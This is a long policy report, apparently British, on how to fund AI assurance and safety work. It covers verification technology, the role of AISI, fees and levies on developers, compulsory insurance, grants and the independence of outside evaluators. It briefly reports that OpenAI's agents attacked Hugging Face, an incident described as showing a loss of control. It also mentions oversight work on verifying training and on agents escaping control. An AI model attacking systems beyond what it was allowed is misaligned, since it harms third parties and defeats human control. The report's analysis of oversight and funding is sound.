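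A good reason to start by qualifying people is that a qualified auditor can adopt a better method as soon as one appears. But a qualification doesn't stop a client from choosing the most lenient auditor, and it will take time to create. The department asked a group of outside organisations to spend its first year on groundwork, including a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assurers need. The group launched in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the professional body for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and could benefit from running one.

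The government could therefore introduce compulsory assurance gradually, starting with uses where the risk is high and a good test exists, such as medical imaging, and waiting in areas where experts still disagree about what to measure. This would give notice of future demand without making firms buy tests that don't work.

### A £10 million start on verification

Verification technology would let governments or companies prove claims about how someone is developing or using AI. For example, if countries agreed to limit the training of new models, an inspector would want to check whether a data centre that claimed to be answering users' questions was secretly training a model, without seeing the users' data or the owner's trade secrets.

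In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton argues that the UK could lead in AI verification for about £10 million. He runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that works on verification, and discloses that the article promotes its interests. In August 2026, he estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million on verification for international agreements and had only about 15 full-time engineers working on it.

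These numbers make it plausible that a small sum would have a large effect. If an engineer costs £250,000 a year, £10 million pays for a team of ten for four years, which would increase the worldwide total by two-thirds. But the numbers come from someone who wants the money, and being first in the field is worth much less if it stays tiny.

Milton suggests that every AI data centre in the world might eventually use the technology, but data centre owners would have little reason to install it unless a treaty, a law or a customer required it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but they did not offer to buy the tools. Businesses that want proof that they are getting the AI model they paid for may be an earlier market.

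An advance market commitment would be premature, because its specification would depend on an agreement that nobody has negotiated. Grants and experiments make more sense. Milton proposes trials in British data centres, similar to the mock weapons inspections that the UK held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether inspectors could confirm compliance without learning secrets.

His first step would require no grants. AISI would review existing projects, including Amodo's, and could try to disguise a model's training so that their tools missed it. If AISI succeeded easily, the government would have learned cheaply that the technology wasn't ready. If it failed after a serious attempt, the case for spending the £10 million would be stronger, preferably through an open competition, since Amodo would be an obvious applicant.

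### AISI as an anchor for the market

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support the domestic assurance industry more directly. Inspect would become the standard testing software for companies and public bodies, which would make it cheaper for new firms to enter the market. AISI would also help decide what assurance the government should require when it buys AI, especially for critical infrastructure. UKAS could then certify British firms able to provide it.

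Requiring government suppliers to hold an assurance certificate would create demand without a new law, since a supplier that refused could still sell to private customers. The certificate might also help assurance firms win private work. The government could test the requirement on its own suppliers before deciding whether to impose it on the whole economy.

But AISI would be supplying the tools, shaping the rules and influencing which firms could compete. If Inspect had a flaw, many firms might make the same mistake. A separate body could reduce this risk by checking some of the results with different software. Limiting the work to British firms could also raise prices or leave too few qualified bidders, so this restriction is easier to justify for military systems than for an office chatbot.

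AISI would also need people who understand the settings where organisations use AI, or it could leave some of the requirements to sector regulators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the role would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. They don't want AISI to become a research funder, whereas Milton wants it to give grants for verification. ARIA could give those grants instead, while AISI's staff tried to break whatever the grants produced.

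## Could AI companies be made to pay?

Governments could make AI companies pay for assurance through fees, levies, rules about computing power or compulsory insurance. A levy of only 0.25% on the revenue of Britain's AI companies would cover AISI's planned budget. Raising the money is easier than preventing the companies that provide it from influencing the people who test their products. Several companies already support testing voluntarily, but they choose whom to help and can stop at any time.

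### Fees for review

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. The fee for a typical new drug is now more than $4 million, and in return the FDA aims to decide most applications by a deadline. Fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human medicines.

Reviews became much faster after the law passed. America's Government Accountability Office found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The FDA got more reviewers and stricter deadlines at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

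The evidence on safety is mixed. The same office found that safety problems later led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the law and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that turned out to be dangerous. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline, though FDA staff disputed their data. If Carpenter is right, the deadlines that companies got in exchange for their fees may have done more harm than the fees themselves.

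Drug companies also influence how the FDA spends the money. The fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next version with the industry. For the first ten years, the FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs after they went on sale. An AI fee with the same restriction would pay for testing mammography software on old images, but not for finding out that it recalled too many women in London for further tests.

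Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets an annual budget and divides the cost among the firms it regulates, rather than billing mainly for each review. Larger firms generally pay more. A firm that dislikes a decision cannot take its fee to a friendlier regulator. The FCA has still missed serious problems. A 2020 official inquiry found that it had failed to supervise London Capital & Finance properly before the firm collapsed, leaving about 11,600 investors holding £237 million of its bonds. The inquiry mainly blamed poor training and internal communication, so the case is not good evidence of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

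Fees do not guarantee speed either. The MHRA, which charges drug companies for reviews, lost income from European work after Brexit and cut its staff. By 2023 it had a backlog of clinical trial applications.

AISI could charge for its tests. It tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year, so a fee of £1 million per model would raise about £15 million a year, a quarter of its planned budget. A fee of £4 million would cover the whole budget. That fee is less than 0.05% of what Anthropic spent in 2025, and Anthropic could recover it by raising prices very slightly. A start-up might be unable to afford it, so the fee should probably depend on the developer's size.

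AISI's tests are voluntary, so a developer that objected to a fee could refuse to be tested. The FDA can charge fees because no company may sell a new drug in America without its approval. A fee for AI testing would therefore work only if the government made the test compulsory.

From January 2028, Illinois will instead require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission and pay for independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The Gujarat experiment, which made pollution audits more honest, included a similar rule.

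### A levy on revenue, computing power or chips

A levy is easier than a fee to separate from any particular test. In April 2025 the British government began charging gambling companies a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they win from customers, to pay for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. It expected to raise about £100 million a year. Before that, companies chose how much to give, and some gave only token amounts.

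British AI companies had revenue of £23.9 billion in 2024. A 0.25% levy would have raised:

£23.9 billion × 0.0025 ≈ £60 million

That is AISI's planned annual budget. But many of these companies are small and make nothing that AISI would test. The government could charge only the largest developers, as Illinois does, and base the levy on what they sell to British customers. If those sales came to £3 billion a year, the rate would have to be 2%.

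Customers would probably bear much of the cost. In a simple competitive market, their share of a small levy is:

customers' share = s ÷ (s + d)

Here *s* is the percentage by which companies cut supply when they receive 1% less for each sale, and *d* is the percentage by which customers cut purchases when the price rises by 1%. Gan cites estimates that *d* is just above 1 for the text that language models process, at least in the short run. If *d* is 1 and *s* is 3, customers pay £45 million of a £60 million levy and the companies pay £15 million.

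Experience with a similar tax suggests that companies pass on the cost. In 2020 Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Google then added a 2% charge to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%. If AI companies passed on a 2% tax in the same way, a hospital that spends £100,000 a year on AI might pay up to £2,000 more. That may be fair, since people who use AI benefit from knowing that it works.

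A developer can't avoid a levy on British sales by moving its offices or computers abroad. Retaliation by the American government is a bigger risk, since most of the leading developers are American. In 2025 Canada abandoned its tax on digital services after the US broke off trade talks over it.

A levy on computing power would be much easier to avoid. Suppose British data centres sell £2 billion of AI computing a year. A 3% levy would raise £60 million if all the work stayed in Britain. If a fifth of it moved to Norway, the levy would raise only £48 million, and British data centres would lose £400 million in sales. Training is especially easy to move because no customer is waiting for an answer.

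A tax on chips has the same weakness, since a developer can rent chips in another country. At a rate of 1%, a company that bought £1 billion of chips for a British data centre would pay a one-off £10 million. The government would also have to exempt its own supercomputers to avoid taxing itself. A chip tax makes more sense for the US, where most of the largest buyers are. Jones ends his paper on AI safety spending by asking whether such a tax should fund safety research.

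Companies could also pool their money without a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Each would pay roughly $10–50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie say is similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Five companies would contribute $50–250 million, compared with the roughly $80 million a year that AISI plans to spend.

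Capital spending is a convenient base because it grows as developers build more, but it would miss a developer that rents its computers, since the owner of the data centre, such as a cloud company, does the capital spending. If governments made this scheme compulsory, they would have to count rented computing power as well.

The most important part of the proposal is that the fund would choose and pay the assessors, so an assessor who criticised one developer could still get work from the fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would have to move to a different company after a set time. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If the developers also wrote the rules on who qualifies as an assessor,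 they could exclude their toughest critics before the fund chose anyone.

### A required share of computing power

A government could require developers to use a share of their computing power for safety research, instead of collecting money from them. This could direct far more resources to safety than the levies above. If a developer spends £10 billion a year on computing, raising the safety share from 5% to 15% would redirect £1 billion, more than 16 times AISI's planned budget.

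Gan asks where that computing power should come from. A developer could take it from customers, who would get less service, or from capability research, the work of making its models more powerful.

The model starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

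At any moment, the danger is:

danger = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

In this formula, *h* is the danger of having AI at its current level for another month, and *k* is the danger of making it more powerful. *S* is the amount of safety knowledge so far. Each time *S* rises by about 0.7, the danger halves. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is:

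P = 1 − e^(−H)

Safety knowledge grows even without extra computing power, because the developer learns from the models it already has. If *s* is the share of computing power that goes to safety, the speed of learning compared with normal is:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5%)

Raising the safety share from 5% to about 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. The gain is useful because what the developer learns early keeps reducing the danger later.

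In Gan's main case, the regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value they would have got during the 18 months. Because the value of the service depends on the square root of the computing power behind it, customers can give up nearly a quarter of their computing power and stay within that limit. Their share of computing power falls from 45% to about 35%, and safety research gets the difference.

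If the safety share stays at about 15% throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer does most of the safety research early, the probability falls to 51%. Safety research then gets more than a third of all computing power at first and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Customers give up less service when the research is done early, because the computers and models are still relatively weak.

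If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. The total danger, *H*, drops by about 49% in both cases, although the fall in probability looks smaller here.

#### When should capability research give up computing power?

Taking one percentage point of computing power from capability research extends the 18 months by about three days. This gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level. In the main case, a small transfer from capability research therefore cuts the danger by 25% more than the same transfer from customers.

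But customers can lose a lot from the delay. Gan assumes that once AI outperforms the best experts, the developer no longer needs capability research. If customers can use all the computing power this frees, each day of delay deprives them of a lot of service, and they lose 68% more when computing power is taken from research than when it is taken from them directly. In that case, the computing power should come from customers. If they can't use any of what is freed, they lose 6% less when it is taken from research, so capability research should contribute as well.

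The dividing line is 63.5%. If customers could use more than that share of the developer's computing power after the 18 months, they are the cheaper source. Other assumptions can change the answer:

| Situation | Who should give up computing power? |
|---|---|
| Customers could later use more than 63.5% | Customers |
| Customers could later use less than 63.5% | Capability research too |
| Capability research starts with more than 64% | Capability research, whatever customers could later use |
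| Capability research starts with less than 42% | Customers, whatever they could later use |
| The regulator lets customers lose more than about 30% of their service | Capability research too, even if customers could later use everything |

Real developers may be on either side of the 64% line. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 62% of its spending on computing in 2025 went on something other than serving paying customers, rising to at least 73% in the first half of 2026. The 73% figure suggests that capability research is the better source. But both figures include free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the true share for research could be below 64%.

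In the main case, the source matters much less than the timing. Even when customers can't use the extra computing power later, cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one percentage point more than well-timed safety research alone.

#### How much weight can the result bear?

The fall from 75% to 51% is calculated from assumptions and is not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40%, a figure also based on the group's judgement. Anyone who doubts that a 12-month pause would help that much should also doubt that extra computing power would.

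The result also depends on whether safety research makes AI more powerful. If it doesn't, a regulator could fix constant shares before knowing how well safety research works and lose almost nothing. If it does, and customers can later use all the spare computing power, a fixed rule could leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed choice would.

Enforcement would be difficult because the developer would do the research itself. An inspector can count chips and may be able to tell whether they are being used to train a model or to serve customers. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, so a developer could relabel its existing work as safety research. Even developers' own promises can be short-lived. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far for research on controlling AI much smarter than people,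 over four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

A government could make the rule harder to evade by requiring developers to give part of the share to outside researchers. An independent body would choose the projects, and the developer would supply the computing power. This would also help with assurance, since independent testers often can't afford to run large experiments.

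### Compulsory insurance and liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The threat of such lawsuits gives developers a reason to test their models. But any damages would go to the state or the victims, so a lawsuit would not directly pay for shared test methods.

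Liability is also a weak deterrent to the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth £50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing £500 billion of damage. The expected damage is £500 million a year. But the developer is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the damage. It can lose at most £50 billion, so its expected loss is £50 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

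Compulsory insurance could increase the incentive. If the law required £200 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about £200 million a year, and the developer could reduce it by becoming safer. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the company did not fund the research.

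Insurers can make customers safer by charging risky companies more, making them pay the first part of any claim, inspecting them, or refusing to cover those that ignore safety rules. Insurers in some industries have also paid for safety research and campaigned for stricter regulation. In other industries, they have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to fill in checklists and hide information that might be used against them in court.

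#### When would an insurer pay for research?

An insurer gains from safety research that leads to fewer or smaller claims. Suppose a £10 million project would reduce the expected claims against each of five AI developers by £4 million. If five insurers each cover one developer, none will pay £10 million to save £4 million. An insurer covering all five would save £20 million, so the project would be worth funding.

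This helps to explain why Trout favours a single specialist insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want them to be careful. The developers might still agree to be lenient with one another, so a regulator would have to supervise the insurer.

Trout recommends a law requiring AI developers to carry a lot of insurance, but only against catastrophic risks. The law would also ban "pure captives", which are insurers owned by the company they insure. If a developer insured itself through its own subsidiary, no outsider would have money at stake when it took a risk.

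Such an insurer is unlikely to appear without a law, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. If the government required a small amount of cover for every kind of AI risk, many insurers would probably compete to sell cheap policies. They would have little reason to pay for research that also helped their rivals, and most would just set a price or exclude whatever they could not estimate.

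Insurers also have less to improve when the risks are small or the victims are customers, who can stop buying the product. Trout thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product.

Those risks are also the hardest to price, because there is no record of AI catastrophes. If the true chance of the £500 billion disaster were one in 10,000, the fair premium for £200 billion of cover would be £20 million rather than £200 million. An insurer would have to rely on expert judgement, as insurers of nuclear power and terrorism have done.

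It would also struggle to find £200 billion. A realistic law would probably require much less cover, leaving victims or taxpayers to pay for the rest of a very large disaster. Similarly, American nuclear power companies must buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but the law limits their total liability to about $16 billion. Congress would decide who pays for anything beyond that.

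Customers and shareholders would pay the premiums, as they would a levy. But a levy can fund any useful test, while an insurer will pay only for work that reduces its own claims. Koivula and Tlaie suggest combining insurance with independent testing by giving developers a large discount if they pass a credible assessment. This would work only if the insurer could tell a careful assessment from a superficial one.

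### Grants and free use of AI

The clearest example of voluntary funding is the AI Safety Fund, which the leading developers set up in late 2023. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with charitable donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, which gave the companies less control over the grants.

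The fund is worth a little over $10 million. Even if Anthropic had provided all of it, that would have been less than 0.1% of the company's spending in 2025. Demand for grants was much greater than supply. The grants announced in December 2025 were chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says that the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

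AI companies may contribute much more to Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab. HM Treasury announced in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, in addition to the £100 million the government has promised.

Credits are worth less to the laboratory than the same amount of cash. It can't use them to pay scientists or buy equipment, and it may not need £200 million of AI. The credits also cost the companies less than their stated value. If OpenAI and Anthropic can supply £1 of credits for 40p, the whole offer would cost them at most £80 million. The companies might recover some of that later if the laboratory built its systems around their models and then had to pay full price.

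The credits will also be a valuable gift to the British government from two companies whose models AISI tests. AISI and the laboratory are separate, so this need not affect any test. But ministers might be more reluctant to publish a damaging result if a large project depended on the companies' goodwill. The government could reduce this risk by agreeing with the companies in advance that they cannot withdraw the credits because of anything AISI reports.

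### Who pays the outside evaluators?

Some of the best-known outside evaluators don't accept money from the developers they assess, but they still depend on them for free computing power and for access to unreleased models and internal information.

The clearest case is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, according to its *Why donate?* page. AISI helps fund METR, so British taxpayers already pay for some of its work. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, almost as much as AISI plans to spend in a year.

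But METR uses a lot of free AI from the developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a disclosure in which METR acknowledged that free use and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

Other evaluators are funded differently. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from six technology companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has a $36 million grant from a philanthropic funder, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

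OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers money or credits to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. An assessor may still hope for another contract. The document's sample contract terms also require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research.

| Evaluator | What it has assessed or will assess | Who pays? |
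|---|---|---|
| METR | Risks at Anthropic and OpenAI | Donors and some public bodies; developers provide free AI |
| Redwood Research | The Hugging Face attack | A philanthropic grant |
| AVERI | A Google model | Google paid nothing for the test; AVERI accepts credits from developers |
| Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Training, tests and safeguards at OpenAI | OpenAI offers pay or credits to all assessors, but some decline |
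| Faculty | Anthropic's models | Owned by Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic |

Faculty's case shows that an evaluator can have a conflict of interest other than a direct fee. Anthropic's outside evaluators should not own its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Even if Faculty took no fee for its assessments, a harsh report could hurt Accenture's sales.

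#### What access did the companies give?

In September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised at the White House to work with independent evaluators. In October Anthropic gave broader access, letting six employees of the evaluator METR use its offices, equipment and internal systems, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can remove certain confidential details from METR's reports but cannot block the findings, and METR can publicly object to the removals.

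Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

OpenAI's boss, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire offered less. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consultancy than an independent audit.

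None of the four can read employees' internal messages, a researcher told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

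These limits can determine what an evaluator finds. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their report could explain much of what OpenAI's agents did, but not how training had led them to do it, because the scope agreed with the company excluded that question.

A developer can also weaken a test by giving evaluators too little time, without paying anyone or changing the report. SecureBio had only four working days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, so it had to reduce the scope of its assessment. Several evaluators have adopted a standard under which at least 20 working days are often necessary.

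Better technology could remove some reasons for refusing access. In August 2026 AVERI tested a small Google model inside a sealed part of a computer, so that Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not copy the model. The method should add less than 5% to the cost of computing, but the legal agreements and code checks took much more effort. Google's services still verified part of the seal, and AVERI did not publish a safety score.

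Public money or a levy could pay for the AI that METR now uses for free, so that METR would not risk losing it by publishing a critical report. METR would still need the developer's agreement or a legal requirement to get four more weeks with an unreleased model or the right to question any employee.

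## Could philanthropy or groups of governments share the cost?

Philanthropy already pays for much more AI safety work than the British government. Charitable funders gave about $570 million in 2025, more than six times AISI's budget for 2025–26, though nearly three-quarters of it came from one organisation. Governments share far less of the cost with each other. Each has a reason to let others pay for work that benefits everyone, and the UK's plan for a G20 agreement on AI so far includes no common fund.

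### Who gives, and for what?

The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a platform for charitable grants and appears on its own list. Many of the numbers are its best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Technical safety, security, training new people |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber threats, model safety, young people |
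| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Projects it recommends to wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Safety work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Reducing the risk of extinction |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Projects that part-time evaluators choose |
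| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mostly individuals and new organisations |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but actual spending on AI safety will probably be lower. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks of every kind. Its public database listed only about $287 million of 2026 grants by mid-October, although that left out at least $160 million for a single organisation. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants but had not published a list by November. Some money is also counted twice, because one funder gives through another.

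The 2025 column has similar but smaller problems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports several causes, and about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

Most of these donors focus on catastrophic risks. When Coefficient invited people to found new safety organisations in September 2026, it said it would automatically reject proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A shared test of mammography software would not qualify. Philanthropy can therefore support the kind of work AISI does, but a hospital that wants better evidence about a diagnostic tool will need another source of funding.

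### Quick decisions by a few people

Small charitable grants can arrive quickly. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, offers grants of up to $20,000. Its application takes about 15 minutes, and it decides in five days on average. Larger grants take longer. Coefficient promises decisions within three months for some programmes, and by November Schmidt Sciences had not announced the winners of two competitions it had meant to decide by the summer.

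Donors can also back ideas that a minister might struggle to defend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5–20 million for getting leading AI developers to inspect one another's security. If no developer agrees, the donors keep their money and don't have to justify the attempt to a parliamentary committee. Coefficient is willing to put between $200,000 and more than $200 million into a new organisation, depending on its stage.

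But the field depends on very few donors. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. If Coefficient had cut its 2025 giving by a fifth, the field would have lost about $82 million, roughly what AISI plans to spend in a year. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which relied on the fortunes of a cryptocurrency exchange's owners, became a major donor to AI safety, but the exchange collapsed within months and the money disappeared. By then, some people had left their jobs to start new organisations.

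Some donors also have ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so an evaluator it funded might hesitate to publish something that would lower the company's value. Other funders have tried to avoid such conflicts. Coefficient invests in some AI companies but by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it doesn't profit from the policies it supports. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

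Donors also have no public mandate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2–4 million through "Freedom", one of three tracks in its 2026 round. That track received $31 million, the most of the three. The change may have been wise, but only two donors had to agree to it. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, also wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, political choices that voters would normally expect to make through a government.

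These weaknesses matter less for a one-off research project than for an institution that has to last. If a donor pays for a free testing tool and then loses interest, everyone who relies on the tool has to find someone else to maintain it.

### The Alignment Project

The UK has tried combining public and private money. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI do what people intend. It started with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million.

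| Contributor | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5m in cloud computing credits |
| Canada | C$1m (about £0.5m) |
| All others, including the UK, Australia, Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities | About £16m if the total includes Amazon's credits, £21m if not |

The announcements do not separate the remaining amounts, so it is unclear how much British taxpayers paid or how much private money they attracted.

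The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applicants, helped them improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. It funded 60, at an average of £450,000 each. Funding the other 41 at that average would have cost about £18 million more, though the reviewers may have thought some of them too weak.

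The winners are doing basic research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A team at Stanford is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. An assurance firm probably couldn't sell any of this research soon, so grants suit these projects better than prizes or purchase promises.

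At the average grant size, OpenAI's contribution paid for about 12 projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the money did not influence how AISI chose them. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* questioned whether a scheme that relies so heavily on companies can be independent. The risk to independence is smaller than when a company pays for a test of its own model, because most of these projects don't evaluate any company. But OpenAI provided a fifth of the fund, so AISI would have noticeably less money for grants if OpenAI left.

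A government can join a common fund and still spend its money at home, as Canada has done. The Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million for the project. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the money supports four Canadian research teams, with C$165,000 each for a first year and a possible second. Canadian voters may find this easier to accept than grants to foreigners. If every country did the same, though, the best proposal might go unfunded because its own country's money had run out.

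The fund has also proved temporary. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher can't rely on a fund like this to pay for a five-year hire.

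### Why countries spend too little

Suppose the UK spends £100 million on safety research that is worth £1 billion to the world, and that everyone in the world benefits equally. The UK has about 69 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.84%, so its share of the benefit is:

£1 billion × 0.0084 ≈ £8.4 million

The UK pays the whole cost but gets less than a hundredth of the benefit, so it ends up more than £90 million worse off even though the world as a whole is £900 million better off. To break even as the only funder, the UK would need a programme that produced about £119 of benefit worldwide for every £1 spent. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would need about £24.

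A larger group of governments has a much better reason to pay. The G20 has two-thirds of the world's population, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), so together its members would break even if each £1 they spent produced £1.50 of worldwide benefit.

Each member would still be tempted to leave the others to pay, which economists call free-riding. If the G20 split the £100 million by population, the UK's share would be about £1.3 million. If the UK refused and the programme shrank by that amount, the world would lose about £13 million of benefit, but the UK would bear only about £100,000 of that loss. Every other member could make the same calculation.

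The harm from free-riding depends on the type of work being funded. One good test method is enough for everyone, so it may not matter if most countries contribute nothing. But if nine countries make developers guard a dangerous model and a tenth lets people download it, the nine may have wasted their money.

### Why one country might pay anyway

The benefits of safety work are rarely spread so evenly. In the example above, the UK breaks even if a tenth of the £1 billion stays in Britain, which might happen for several reasons.

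First, the government has its own computers to protect. In November 2026 hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that the hackers had used AI tools, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), though investigators had not finished their work. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the prime minister also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. If AISI learns what a new model can do before criminals get it, British agencies have time to prepare.

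A country that builds the tools also influences how others use them. Several national institutes already use AISI's Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that British firms would benefit from hiring people trained on it. They also think the UK can act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. That influence is hard to value, and it would shrink if AISI lost its early access to American models again.

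Protecting British lives from the worst risks could be enough to justify AISI's budget, even if the UK didn't count the benefits to people in other countries.

### What other governments spend

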